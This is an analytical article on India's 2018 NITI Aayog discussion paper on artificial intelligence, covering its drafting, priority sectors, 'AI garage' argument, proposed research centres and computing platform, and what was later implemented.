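# India's 2018 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence (#AIForAll)

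## What the 2018 paper is and how it came to be written

NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* is a discussion paper on how India should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI), which it defines as the ability of machines to perform cognitive tasks such as perceiving, learning and making decisions. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published the paper online on 4 June 2018 under the slogan #AIForAll. The paper, which is more than a hundred pages long, recommends that the state take the lead in five sectors where NITI Aayog expects private firms to do too little. It also proposes new research centres and presents India as a place to develop AI products that other developing countries could use. Ministers and officials have since cited the paper as India's national AI strategy, which is more than NITI Aayog claimed for it in 2018.

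### NITI Aayog and its mandate

NITI Aayog, short for National Institution for Transforming India, replaced the Planning Commission, which dated from 1950. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Resolution* (2015), which created it on 1 January of that year, separates the "strategy" of governance from its "process" and assigns the strategy to NITI Aayog, as a think tank that offers the central and state governments "strategic and technical advice". The prime minister chairs it and the chief ministers of the states sit on its governing council, so its views reach the top of government easily. But it cannot make law, and ministries normally carry out programmes, though NITI Aayog's *Objectives and Features*, its current description of itself, names the Atal Innovation Mission as its own flagship initiative. The founding resolution also lets it monitor and evaluate programmes that others run.

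The commerce ministry was the first to act on AI, setting up a task force in August 2017 under V. Kamakoti, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, as OpenGov Asia reported. Its members came from large companies, startups, universities, law, medicine and finance, according to slides by Kamakoti. They delivered their report in January 2018, and it came out on 21 March, according to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation. Their main proposal was a National Artificial Intelligence Mission that would join several ministries and coordinate AI work across government. They put the cost at 1,200 crore rupees (12 billion rupees, or about $185 million at the time), according to Analytics India Magazine. They also wanted better data protection before any push for data sharing, as the Carnegie Endowment (2018) noted.

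In his budget speech of 1 February 2018, published by the Government of India, finance minister Arun Jaitley announced that NITI Aayog "will initiate a national program to direct our efforts" in AI. He also gave the Department of Science and Technology a separate mission on cyber-physical systems (software-controlled machines such as robots), with money for research and training that also covered AI. A week later the Committee of Secretaries, a meeting of the ministries' top civil servants, asked NITI Aayog for a "National Strategy Plan". C. R. Chaudhary, a junior commerce minister, described this sequence in a written reply to parliament on 25 July 2018, which appears on the tax news site TaxTMI and in SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission* (2018). The reply also mentions four other committees on AI at MeitY, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information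 Technology, which dealt with data platforms, national missions, skills and research, and security and ethics.

Four parts of the government worked on AI policy in 2018, with no settled division of labour. NITI Aayog's instructions were also slightly inconsistent, since Jaitley had announced a programme and the secretaries wanted a plan. NITI Aayog delivered a discussion paper.

### Who wrote it

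Work began about a year before publication, with a meeting chaired by NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant. FactorDaily, an Indian technology news site, reports that discussions over the following months kept returning to whether India needed AI and, if so, for what. Anna Roy, a government economist and NITI Aayog's adviser on industry, led the drafting. In the acknowledgements, she credits her colleagues Arnab Kumar, Punit Shukla, Aalekh Sharan and Tanay Mahindru with the writing, and three more with providing input.

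Roy then thanks the outsiders: the Wadhwani Institute for AI, which works on AI for social purposes; Manish Gupta of Videoken; Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab; the chip makers Nvidia and Intel; IBM; NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's trade body; and the consultancies McKinsey and Accenture. Roy thanks Accenture again for its "special contribution" to producing the report. Accenture supplied the paper's growth forecast and several of its diagrams. One appendix, a primer on machine learning, replicates a McKinsey guide for executives, and the appendix on other countries' strategies cites McKinsey in a footnote.

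NITI Aayog discloses all this, and none of it shows that vendors steered the recommendations. But several contributors had commercial interests in AI. Nvidia and Intel make chips for the kind of shared computing platform the paper proposes, and IBM was NITI Aayog's partner in a pilot project to predict crop yields in ten districts. Roy's list includes no state government, farmers' organisation or civil-liberties group, although Roy told FactorDaily that nothing could happen without the states, which are responsible for health and education.

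### The argument

NITI Aayog sets three aims for India. AI should raise economic growth, and it should promote social inclusion by helping people whom markets for medical care, credit or farming advice currently do not reach. India should also become an "AI garage", where firms develop and test tools that other emerging economies can adopt.

The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence treats AI as a new factor of production beside labour and capital. It predicts that AI will automate tasks that need some adaptability, make existing workers and equipment more productive, and spread innovations from one industry to the next along the supply chain. It cites Accenture's estimate that AI could raise India's annual growth rate by 1.3 percentage points by 2035. NITI Aayog repeats the estimate without giving the assumptions behind it or saying whether growth would be higher throughout the period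 or only towards its end. An extra 1.3 points every year for a decade would leave the economy roughly 13 percent larger than otherwise, compared with little more than 1 percent if the increase lasted a single year. The forecast is weak support for a national policy because it comes from a firm that advises companies on adopting AI and helped to produce the paper.

NITI Aayog concedes in the paper that India is "some distance away" from regularly producing pioneering AI. It sees an advantage in moving late, because India can adapt technology developed elsewhere to its own needs while building up research capacity. But it also warns twice, in the main text and in the McKinsey-sourced appendix, that countries which wait a few years before adopting an AI strategy are unlikely to catch up. The two claims are compatible if India adopts its strategy early, even though it develops the technology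 late. The advantage then depends on quick action after the paper and on foreign technology staying open to Indian users.

The paper's executive summary lists five barriers to AI adoption and a later chapter lists six, and the two lists also differ in other ways.

| Barrier | Executive summary | Later chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Lack of usable data and ways to share it | The same |
| Expertise | Too little expertise in research and application | Two items: weak research, and too few skilled people and training places |
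| Cost | High cost of resources, low awareness among adopters | The same |
| Privacy | Privacy and security concerns, no formal rules on anonymising data | Unclear rules on privacy, security and ethics |
| Collaboration | No collaborative approach to adoption | Not a separate item |
| Intellectual property | Not listed | Rules that give too little incentive for research and adoption |

The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence uses healthcare as its example of how such barriers combine. India had a policy on electronic health records, but hospital chains interpreted "digitising records" in different ways and so could not readily share data. Because similar problems appeared in all five sectors, NITI Aayog chose remedies that applied across them, grouped under research, skills, adoption and responsible use.

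The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence proposes Centres of Research Excellence (COREs) for fundamental research, International Centres for Transformational AI (ICTAIs) for applied research, and fellowships to keep doctoral students in India. To encourage adoption, it recommends a National AI Marketplace (NAIM) for data and models, and calls for government bodies to be early customers. It also proposes ethics councils, a data protection framework and rules on liability to support responsible use.

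The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence predicts that automation will displace workers. It proposes tax holidays to encourage firms to create new jobs that need little training, above all in data annotation, the labelling of images, text or speech so that a machine can learn from them. Employers who retrain staff would get tax breaks and grants. Colleges would give credit for online courses, graduates from other fields could take bridge courses in AI, and schools would get AI modules through the Atal Tinkering Labs, a network of school workshops. A standing committee would track how AI affects employment.

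The paper's last chapter sets all this out in a long table with a column for the government's role. Most entries in that column are actions (identify, incentivise, establish, explore) with no indication of who should take them. Intellectual property is the only area where NITI Aayog names the departments that should act, the Ministry of Corporate Affairs and the industry department.

### The diagnosis of Indian research

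The 2018 paper is most candid about India's weakness in AI research, which forms much of its case for new centres. India produced 2.6 million graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2016, second only to China and more than four times the American number, but very few went into AI research. The *Global AI Talent Report 2018*, a survey of LinkedIn profiles, found 386 people in India among 22,000 PhD-educated AI researchers worldwide, under 2 percent, which ranked the country tenth. It also counted 44 presenters from India at leading AI conferences, which ranked the country thirteenth.

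NITI Aayog acknowledges that these methods have biases, such as leaving out researchers without a LinkedIn profile, and adds its own estimate. Based on conversations with leading researchers, it concludes that fewer than 50 people in India were doing serious AI research, most of them at the IITs, their sister institutes of information technology and the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. It calls this evidence anecdotal and does not define "serious". Still, the estimate is of the same order of magnitude as the conference count.

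India ranked fifth in the world for AI papers between 2010 and 2016, but nineteenth by h-index, which combines output with citations. A country has an h-index of 100 if 100 of its papers have at least 100 citations each. NITI Aayog infers that India produces many papers but few useful ones. The inference is plausible, but the h-index figures go back to 1996 rather than 2010. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so some of the gap may reflect a late start rather than poor work. A figure for citations per paper would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

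Companies accounted for only 14 percent of India's AI publications from 2001 to 2016, and Indian subsidiaries of foreign firms wrote about 70 percent of those. Tata Consultancy Services was the only Indian company among the ten that published the most. India has over 750 universities, but 15 academic institutions produced more than 42 percent of all the papers. The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence interprets this as a sign that Indian research relies on "individual brilliance" where it needs institutions.

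### A strategy or a discussion paper

Other governments had got there before India, and NITI Aayog reviews what they did. China's plan of July 2017 aimed at world leadership by 2030 and a domestic AI industry worth $150 billion, and the authors expected forthcoming guidelines to allocate responsibilities and set steps for 2020, 2025 and 2030. France, in March 2018, meant to spend €1.3 billion by NITI Aayog's figure and to triple the number of AI graduates within three years. The British government had created an office to deliver AI projects, a £725 million fund for industrial challenges and a £9 million centre for data ethics. (The review shows some haste: the main text has Britain supporting over 1,000 PhD researchers by 2025, and the appendix turns them into 1,000 PhD institutions.)

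India's paper resembles these strategies in its choice of priority sectors and its attention to talent, data and computing, but it has no budget or deadlines and names hardly any agencies. This is odd, because one of the two lessons NITI Aayog draws from China is the value of a plan with a governance structure and clear milestones. The omissions were deliberate. In the introduction Kant calls the paper an "essential pre-read" that should prepare the ground for a national strategy, and a later chapter describes the recommendations as "descriptive rather than prescriptive by design". NITI Aayog explains that it gives no funding targets because those need wide consultation first, and it says only that the cost to the budget would be significant. Roy told FactorDaily the same thing in June 2018, saying that one consultation on the strategy had taken place and implementation was still to come.

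Yet the paper is also titled a strategy, and its executive summary urges India to "take the plunge" by releasing one. Readers at the time mostly accepted the modest description. In *Niti Aayog's Paper on AI is a good first step*, published on the news site Firstpost, Regidi (2018) told readers to expect wider consultations before NITI Aayog settled its recommendations. Kant, meanwhile, promised a task force for speedy implementation, according to *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the paper by the digital-rights group SFLC.in.

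Ministers then began calling the paper a national strategy, although its text had not changed. In Ministry of Planning's *Efforts in area of artificial intelligence* (2018), a reply to parliament that December, the planning minister called it a "discussion paper" and, in the next sentence, "the National Strategy". By July 2019 the health minister had dropped the "discussion paper" label, telling parliament in Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Artificial Intelligence in Public Health System* (2019) that NITI Aayog had released "India's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence" after extensive consultation. In the same reply, the minister said NITI Aayog was still working on the institutions and funding to put the strategy into effect. That December, Ministry of Planning's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), another reply, again described the implementation details as unfinished.

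The newer description has lasted. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, was still presenting the paper as the national strategy in February 2026, and the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser credits its launch to the Government of India as a whole. The OECD's database of AI policies lists it as *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, with NITI Aayog as the responsible body. Nandi (2025) traces India's policy on responsible AI through a series of documents, starting with this paper.

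The paper is not legally binding. It has some political value because ministries can cite it, but it did not settle who would act on it. In 2019 NITI Aayog and MeitY openly disagreed over this, and the government formed a committee under its principal scientific adviser to resolve the dispute, according to Global Government Forum's *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles* (2019). MeitY won the right to implement the national AI mission and NITI Aayog kept a supporting role in planning, according to a trade-press report, *MeitY gets go ahead to implement National AI Mission*. When the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, it also placed that programme under MeitY.

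## The five priority sectors and the "AI garage" argument

NITI Aayog chose its five sectors for their benefits to society rather than their commercial promise. It argued that the state should lead where those benefits far exceed what a private developer can earn, because companies adopt AI mainly when it raises revenue or profit. It considered technical and regulatory obstacles less important to their decisions. It also cited a McKinsey survey in which the industries furthest ahead with AI planned to increase their spending on it the most, so the others were likely to fall further behind.

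Economists use the term "externalities" for benefits that go to people outside a transaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program for spotting crop disease costs 10 crore rupees to build and would prevent 50 crore in food losses across the country, but farmers can pay only 6 crore for it. No firm will build it, although the country would gain from it.

This rule excludes banking and manufacturing. Banks were already using AI to detect fraud and score borrowers, and a Boston Consulting Group study ranked India third in the world for AI in manufacturing, with 19 percent of companies using it to a significant extent. The 2018 paper also lists retail and energy as promising sectors but leaves them out of the five. Retail's omission is easy to understand, but energy's is harder, since a better-run grid that wastes less coal power benefits people who never pay for the software.

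The evidence behind the rule is weak. McKinsey placed agriculture in the bottom third of 19 sectors for the potential value of AI, and NITI Aayog cites this as a reason private firms had stayed away. But the estimate would also be low if AI had little to offer farmers. Only an estimate of the wider social benefit could show which explanation is right, and NITI Aayog gives none for any of the five sectors.

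### Do all five sectors meet the rule?

Agriculture, healthcare and education meet this criterion reasonably well, because many of the people who would gain cannot pay. Healthcare is a less clear case, since NITI Aayog itself calls it one of the hottest areas for AI startups. Private money was plainly arriving, though not necessarily for rural patients. Smart cities qualify instead because city governments buy street lighting and traffic control regardless of what private firms do, so the state already leads.

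Mobility is the weakest case because private investors were not neglecting it. NITI Aayog reports that most large AI investments of the previous two years had gone into autonomous vehicles because of their market potential. The best defence of including mobility is that congestion, pollution and crashes harm people other than the driver who causes them. That justifies public spending on traffic signals and railway safety, but it is a much weaker argument for another of NITI Aayog's suggestions, that Indian manufacturers develop autonomous vehicles for export.

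The Centre for Internet and Society's *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, a June 2018 response, objects that the priority sectors leave out services, where AI raises questions about users' privacy, and defence, which was omitted while India was chairing United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It adds that NITI Aayog's paper overlooks disabled people, although the commerce ministry's task force had made assistive technology one of its ten domains. The first two objections are partly about regulation, which a rule for choosing where to promote AI could not settle. The third is more damaging, because assistive technology for people with little money fits NITI Aayog's own rule almost perfectly.

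The rule did shape what NITI Aayog asked of others. Its chief executive, Amitabh Kant, said a partnership with Microsoft would help scale up AI in sectors with "a preponderance of public goods", according to Tech Herald's *NITI Aayog, Microsoft India to bring AI benefits to the masses*. In May 2019 Kant wrote to every state and ministry, asking for key projects in the five sectors and an "AI check" on new projects. The government's AI portal, IndiaAI, reported that states had responded with areas such as healthcare, agriculture, public safety, smart cities and the environment, but were still waiting for NITI Aayog to supply successful examples and a network of experts.

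### Healthcare

India had 0.76 doctors and 2.09 nurses per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends 1 and 2.5. Care was also badly distributed. In 2015, more than a fifth of new patients at Tata Memorial Hospital in Mumbai came from four northern and eastern states, travelling over 1,800 kilometres on average. NITI Aayog wanted AI to take over part of the first examination, so that a general doctor or technician could identify the patients who needed a specialist.

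Its main example was diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. NITI Aayog was working with Microsoft and Forus Health, a Bengaluru company that makes a portable eye camera called 3Nethra. Microsoft's software would check whether each photograph was usable and look for signs of disease, even at rural eye camps with poor internet connections.

The two companies and NITI Aayog do not appear to have published results from that pilot. A separate trial that NITI Aayog funded, also using a Forus camera, provides good evidence. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues first compared three companies' programs on 250 patients in and around Chandigarh in 2021. One program flagged 446 of 500 eyes as diseased, while the human grader had found disease in 133. The best program caught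 68 percent of the diseased eyes and cleared 96 percent of the healthy ones.

After the maker of the best program spent four months improving it, the researchers installed it at a health centre in Moga district, Punjab, and screened 343 patients in 2022. It now caught 79 percent of cases serious enough to need referral and cleared 98 percent of those that didn't. That is useful where there would otherwise be no screening, but the program caught only 27 percent of cases of swelling at the centre of the retina.

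Most of the benefit was lost after the screening. Of the 64 patients the clinic referred, only nine are known to have acted on the advice, and five of those went to facilities without eye care. Eleven patients said they were busy with the harvest. The software made up for a shortage of people to read photographs, but not for the shortage of nearby clinics, which NITI Aayog had identified as a central problem.

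NITI Aayog proposed a national collection of labelled cancer pathology images and a related "imaging biobank", both based on concepts from the Tata Memorial Centre. India had more than a million new cancer cases a year and barely 2,000 pathologists with experience of the disease. Researchers needed labelled images to train software that could help general pathologists.

This proposal went furthest. Tata Memorial Centre's *CAIB Data Exploration Portal* lists 1,771 patients with oral cancer and 1,401 with lung cancer in the Cancer Imaging Biobank. According to the portal, the Department of Biotechnology funds the biobank, Tata Memorial runs it, and NITI Aayog is a collaborator. The collection is still small compared with a million cancer cases a year, and it doesn't include breast or cervical cancer, two of the three cancers the government had chosen for mass screening.

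### Agriculture

Farming employed 49 percent of India's workers but produced 16 percent of its output. Only a third of the cropped area had irrigation, so most farmers depended on the monsoon. For some fruit and vegetables, growers received as little as 20 percent of the final price. NITI Aayog expected AI to help farmers time their sowing, manage pests and soil, and forecast prices so they could bargain better with middlemen.

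NITI Aayog and IBM signed a statement of intent on 4 May 2018 to build a model for predicting crop yields, according to IndBiz's *NITI Aayog, IBM to employ AI in agriculture*. The model would combine satellite images, soil tests and weather data to advise farmers in ten "aspirational districts", poor districts that the government has singled out for help. A month later, FactorDaily's *India wants to get AI to serve all* described early results from this and other pilots as encouraging. That was too soon to mean much, since a yield forecast can only really be tested by comparing it with a harvest. NITI Aayog and IBM do not seem to have published such a comparison. A later scheme, YES-TECH, also estimates yields from satellite data and is live in 100 districts, according to ICRISAT's *Yield Estimation using Technology (YES-TECH)*, but nothing shows that it grew out of the IBM project.

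The 2018 paper's most impressive farming figures come from a pilot run by Microsoft and ICRISAT, an international institute for research on dryland crops. They texted farmers the best date to sow and advice on seed and fertiliser, which required only a basic phone. In 2017 the pilot reached more than 3,000 farmers in Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka, and yields rose by 10 to 30 percent, depending on the crop. NITI Aayog does not say what these yields were compared with. If the baseline was the previous year, better rain could account for much of the gain. If it was neighbouring farms, the farmers who signed up may already have been more capable.

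### Education

Indian schools had succeeded in enrolling children, but about 30 percent dropped out before finishing Class 8, and fewer than half of rural children in Class 5 could read a Class 2 text. Teachers were also unevenly distributed, with 174,000 vacancies for elementary teachers in some parts of Uttar Pradesh and 66,000 surplus teachers in others. NITI Aayog suggested software that adapts lessons to each child, marks tests and matches teachers to schools, but acknowledged that schools would first have to digitise their records.

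Andhra Pradesh had gone furthest, working with Microsoft to analyse pupils' marks, sex and family circumstances, and data on school buildings and teachers' skills. The analysis identified about 19,500 probable dropouts in government schools in Visakhapatnam district for the 2018–19 school year, so that officials could counsel the children and their parents.

The 19,500 figure is only the number of children the system flagged. The school year was just starting when NITI Aayog published the paper, so nobody could know how many of those children would have dropped out, how many others the system had missed, or whether counselling kept anyone in school. A fair test would have offered counselling to some flagged pupils and compared them with similar pupils who did not receive it.

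### Smart cities and mobility

The government had already selected 99 cities for its Smart Cities Mission, with expected investment of 204,000 crore rupees (about $30 billion). NITI Aayog proposed adding AI to the sensors and cameras that these cities were installing, to predict demand for services, manage crowds and watch for crime. It cited Surat, in Gujarat, which had more than 600 surveillance cameras, and stated that crime there fell by 27 percent after the city introduced AI-powered safety systems.

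The strategy gives no source or dates for the figure and does not list the crimes it covers. Without the trend in similar cities, readers cannot tell whether the cameras had any effect, and police statistics also change with people's willingness to report crimes. NITI Aayog also recommended monitoring social media for activity that might disturb "public peace", which raises obvious privacy objections.

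NITI Aayog had good reason to include transport among the five sectors. Road crashes killed 146,133 people in India in 2015, and 35 percent of the deaths occurred on national highways, which made up about 2 percent of the road network. NITI Aayog proposed traffic signals that respond to actual traffic, maps of places where crashes cluster, and sensors to detect faults on the railways.

For cars, NITI Aayog reasoned that full autonomy made no economic sense in India because drivers cost too little to be worth replacing. It preferred driver assistance, in which the software acts when its confidence is high and alerts the driver when it is low. The economic argument is sound, but NITI Aayog offers no crash data to support its claim that this hybrid is much safer than unassisted driving and avoids the drawbacks of full autonomy. The hybrid also has its own drawback, since it returns control to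 the driver in the hardest moments, perhaps after a long stretch with little to do.

NITI Aayog argues that the technology was ready for Indian roads because error rates in classifying objects had fallen from 28.5 to 2.5 percent since 2010. Those rates come from tests on labelled photographs, so they are weak evidence of how well the technology would work at a crowded junction at night.

### Public use of AI in 2025

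By 2025, public bodies were using AI, or preparing to, in all five sectors. The healthcare entry below comes from MedTech Spectrum's *AFMS Launches India’s First AI-Driven Community Screening Programme for Diabetic Retinopathy*, and the others come from *Transforming India with AI*, a government briefing from the Press Information Bureau dated 30 December 2025.

| Sector | Activity in 2025 | Responsible body |
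|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Screening for diabetic retinopathy, launched in December for seven locations | Armed Forces Medical Services |
| Agriculture | Kisan e-Mitra, a virtual assistant that helps farmers use government schemes | Ministry of Agriculture |
| Education | A 15-hour AI module from Class 6, and read-aloud tools on the DIKSHA learning platform | National school board and curriculum council |
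| Smart cities | A Centre of Excellence for sustainable cities, which does research | Central government |
| Mobility | A June agreement to use multilingual AI on public-facing railway platforms | Government translation service and railway IT centre |

Several of these resemble ideas in the 2018 paper, but that is weak evidence that the paper influenced them. The Press Information Bureau credits the school module to the National Education Policy of 2020 and the farming assistant to the agriculture ministry. Only the cancer image bank has a documented link, through NITI Aayog, which collaborated on it.

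### The AI garage

The garage argument is that developing countries share many of India's problems, such as too few doctors and low farm yields, and that India is large and varied enough to test solutions to them. A product that works in India can therefore work in other emerging economies. NITI Aayog sums this up by saying that to solve a problem for India is to solve it for "40% or more of the world". The argument adds that Indian IT companies, which already run software projects for clients worldwide, can deliver the product as a service.

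NITI Aayog does not explain the 40 percent figure. It appears to be a share of the world's population, which is a poor guide to demand, since many of the countries concerned have small health and farming budgets. The argument depends mostly on the third step. That step is more plausible for medical images than for farming, because retinas look much the same in Kenya and Karnataka, while soils, crops and languages differ. NITI Aayog concedes that farm products would need adapting to local climates, but does not consider what that would cost.

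The strategy gives the example of a tool for early diagnosis of tuberculosis, which India would develop and refine, then supply to South East Asia and Africa. Something close to this has happened. Qure.ai, a company in Mumbai, sells software abroad that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. But foreign sales do not show how accurate the software is outside India, and patients differ between countries. In southern Africa, for example, many people with tuberculosis also have HIV, which can change how the disease looks on an X-ray.

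The Forus eye camera is a second candidate. NITI Aayog's *Low-Cost, AI-Based Ophthalmic Diagnostics for Millions*, updated in June 2025, credits the camera with reaching more than 20 million patients in over 75 countries, but also gives a figure of 3 million screenings. Microsoft's figure is about 12 million. Even the lowest figure would be an export success. But Forus was founded in 2010, eight years before the strategy paper, and it used Microsoft's cloud to analyse its images. Neither Forus nor Qure.ai is one of the large IT service companies that NITI Aayog expected to deliver AI solutions.

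### Garage or playground

NITI Aayog also calls India a "perfect 'playground'" for companies and institutions from around the world. But if foreign firms refine unfinished products on Indian patients, those patients bear the risk of a missed diagnosis and supply the data, while the firms own the product and keep the profits. In its case for the garage, NITI Aayog sets no terms for any of this. In Kernel's *The MIDAS touch*, an article from the Indian Institute of Science, a researcher named Singh says that many foreign companies are deploying tools for detecting cancer and tuberculosis in India, and that the country has no strong mechanism for evaluating them.

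The best reply is that Indians are worse off if nobody tests these tools in India. Duggal and colleagues invited a foreign company to join their trial with an eye-screening program that the American regulator had already approved. The company left after an interim check showed that the program was raising too many false alarms. A clinic that relied on the American approval would have sent many healthy people to specialists who were already scarce. For the same reason, Singh proposes that India build its own labelled image collections, such as those of MIDAS, and use them to compare foreign and Indian tools.

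This answers the objection about risk, provided that someone independent does the testing and publishes the results. It does not answer the objection about profits, which depends on contracts and on who controls the data. It also creates a problem for the garage argument. If a product approved in the United States has to be tested again in Chandigarh, the same is true of an Indian product in Nairobi or any other place that imports it. "Solved in India" therefore cannot mean solved everywhere, although an Indian product might still be cheaper or closer to what the buyer needs.

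NITI Aayog later broadened the slogan. Its *Annual Report 2019-20* (2020) says that the strategy positions India as the "AI garage of the world", with no mention of 40 percent. By December 2025 the government's language had changed, and the Press Information Bureau gave the vision of the IndiaAI Mission as "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India", which puts domestic users first. The government's plans for the February 2026 AI Impact Summit still involved other countries, with an exhibition for more than 30 of them and a symposium where researchers from India and the rest of the Global South would exchange methods and evidence. That is a more equal relationship than the one in the 2018 paper, in which other developing countries adopt what India builds.

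## The proposed research centres and computing platform, and what became of them

NITI Aayog thought India had too few people who could build the tools an AI garage needs. It also thought academic research was rarely applied outside the laboratory, because universities had no large test sites and little contact with the firms and agencies that might use their results. It proposed new institutions to cover everything from basic research to finished products, and a shared computing platform to serve them all.

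NITI Aayog adapted its outline for the centres from the Department of Science and Technology's plan for a mission on cyber-physical systems, which had four types of centre. One type would do basic research, and the others would turn it into core technologies, applications and commercial products. NITI Aayog simplified this by merging the four types into two. COREs would do basic research and develop core technologies, and ICTAIs would build applications and bring them to market.

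### COREs

The first COREs would be at the Indian Institute of Science, the Indian Statistical Institute and the leading IITs and institutes of information technology. An institute would apply by showing that it had the staff and a workable plan. It could specialise in one or more subjects, such as computer vision, robotics, language, or explainable AI (methods for showing why a model gave a particular answer). Another suggested subject was accurate learning from small data sets, which suited India because labelled data was scarce there. Each CORE would receive 50 to 100 crore rupees (about $7–15 million), including money for large projects. It would also mentor weaker institutions.

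Staffing the centres was the hard part. NITI Aayog wanted to recruit professors from abroad, especially Indians working there, by offering good facilities and pay at international levels. Fellowships would keep doctoral students in the country, and some would later join the faculty. This approach was sensible but slow. By 2019 the plan had grown to 25 centres of both types, while NITI Aayog estimated that India had fewer than 50 serious AI researchers, or about two per centre.

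### ICTAIs and the company that would run them

NITI Aayog suggested starting with ICTAIs in its five priority sectors. A non-profit company, ICTAI Inc., would receive the government's initial contribution, choose which centres to fund, and oversee them. Its management would include government representatives but have an independent private-sector majority.

Each ICTAI would get 200 to 500 crore rupees (about $30–75 million) for its first five years. The government would share this cost with one corporate partner, chosen by competition, which could take a limited ownership stake. In return, the partner would get good training data and computing facilities, and could count its spending towards the social contributions that Indian law requires of large companies.

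Industry leadership of the centres fits awkwardly with NITI Aayog's reason for choosing the five sectors, which was that private firms could not earn enough in them to serve the public well. The incentives might have persuaded a company to join but would not have stopped it from steering its centre towards paying customers. NITI Aayog left that problem to ICTAI Inc. and to each centre's board, on which a large corporate partner would have a say.

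NITI Aayog's preferred model was the PRAIRIE Institute in Paris, where French research bodies worked with companies including Google, Facebook and Microsoft. But PRAIRIE combined basic and applied research in one institute so that researchers could move easily between them. NITI Aayog assigned basic research to COREs and applied research to ICTAIs, and then had to reconnect them by rewarding COREs for commercialising their work through ICTAIs.

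ICTAI Inc. would also run "moonshots", ambitious projects such as software for India's many languages. They would follow the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency, which hires temporary teams of experts for projects with clear goals and deadlines. ICTAI Inc. would have its own budget for these projects, run them without interference from government agencies, and be able to close any that were failing.

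NITI Aayog admired DARPA for achieving so much on a "modest" budget, which it put at $3 billion a year. That was about 20,000 crore rupees, 40 times the maximum for one ICTAI over five years. DARPA is also part of a defence department that can buy what it develops. An ICTAI developing products for rural clinics would have needed state health departments to adopt them, but NITI Aayog gave the states no role in ICTAI Inc.

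### The shared computer and two smaller proposals

AIRAWAT, short for AI Research, Analytics and Knowledge Assimilation Platform, would let the centres, startups and other users share one large cloud computing system, so that each centre didn't have to buy its own. NITI Aayog proposed a capacity of 100 "AI petaflops", similar to a Japanese machine called ABCI. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, and an AI petaflop counts calculations at reduced precision, which are much faster and precise enough for training most models. At the time, Nvidia rated its leading data-centre chip at about 125 trillion such calculations per second, so AIRAWAT would have needed roughly 800 of them. NITI Aayog credits Nvidia for the page of the paper that describes the platform, so a likely supplier helped write the specification.

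Sharing the computing platform made sense because a single university would leave an expensive machine idle for part of the year. But AI's computing needs were growing quickly, so a fixed target set in 2018 would soon look small.

NITI Aayog also proposed an umbrella body, the Centre for Studies on Technological Sustainability (CSTS). It would check whether the new products reached consumers, look for ways to price them affordably and arrange research partnerships abroad. It would also work out how to adapt Indian products for other countries, making it the only proposed institution with direct responsibility for the AI garage. CSTS does not appear in NITI Aayog's later summary of its proposals or in press reports of its 2019 funding request.

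The most ambitious idea was a "CERN for AI", which NITI Aayog took from Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. CERN is the European physics laboratory where many countries share the cost of particle accelerators. Governments and large technology companies would fund the AI centre, which would spread its work across several countries and study subjects such as general AI, privacy and ethics. NITI Aayog offered to coordinate the start. Countries share the cost of CERN largely because few could afford its machines alone, as NITI Aayog points out, but it proposed no comparable shared facility for the AI centre. By early 2020 NITI Aayog had reduced the idea to an international research collaboration called "AI for Alliance".

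### What the centres would have cost

The 2018 paper gives the cost of each centre but not the number of centres. The following year's funding request was for five COREs and 20 ICTAIs. Multiplying those numbers by the 2018 costs gives a rough total.

| Type of centre | Number | Cost of each (crore rupees) | Total (crore rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 5 | 50–100 | 250–500 |
| ICTAI | 20 | 200–500 | 4,000–10,000 |
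| Both | 25 | | 4,250–10,500 |

The total is about $600 million to $1.5 billion at 2019 exchange rates, and roughly 95 percent of it would have gone to the ICTAIs. This split is surprising given the paper's strong concerns about the quality of Indian research. Applied centres cost more because they need test sites and engineers, but NITI Aayog expected COREs to supply the ideas that ICTAIs would develop. With only five COREs for 20 ICTAIs, many ICTAIs would probably have had to get their technology elsewhere.

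NITI Aayog asked for 7,500 crore rupees in 2019, which is near the middle of this range, but the figures are not directly comparable. The request covered three years and included AIRAWAT, according to Swarajya's *NITI Aayog unveils Rs 7500 crore mega plan to extensively develop AI*, while the ICTAI estimate covers five years and includes the companies' share.

If companies paid half of the ICTAI costs and spending was even over the five years, the government would have needed 1,200 to 3,000 crore for the ICTAIs in the first three years. Adding the full cost of the COREs brings this to 1,450 to 3,500 crore, less than half of the request. Either AIRAWAT was very expensive, or NITI Aayog expected to spend heavily at the start or to get much less from companies than the 2018 paper implied. The press reports give no breakdown that would show which explanation is correct.

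### The model ICTAI

On 11 September 2018, before the money for the centres had come through, NITI Aayog announced a "model ICTAI" in Bengaluru with Intel and the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research (Anand, 2018, *NITI Aayog partner with Intel, TIFR to set up model AI Centre*). The centre would work on healthcare, agriculture and mobility, and would test how to govern, staff and equip later ICTAIs.

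The Bengaluru centre probably never operated. None of the three partners appears to have reported an opening, a director or any research. In December 2019, when two members of parliament asked about the status of a centre of excellence for AI, the Ministry of Planning described COREs and ICTAIs only as recommendations. NITI Aayog's account of its AI work for 2019–20 doesn't mention the centre either.

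Two years later, Intel did help to open a similar centre in Hyderabad, with different partners. Intel (2020) announced INAI, an applied AI research centre, with the Telangana state government, the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad and the Public Health Foundation of India. INAI works on healthcare and mobility, two of the three subjects planned for Bengaluru. Intel's country head, Nivruti Rai, spoke for the company at both announcements. INAI's projects include one on road safety in Telangana and another on disease surveillance.

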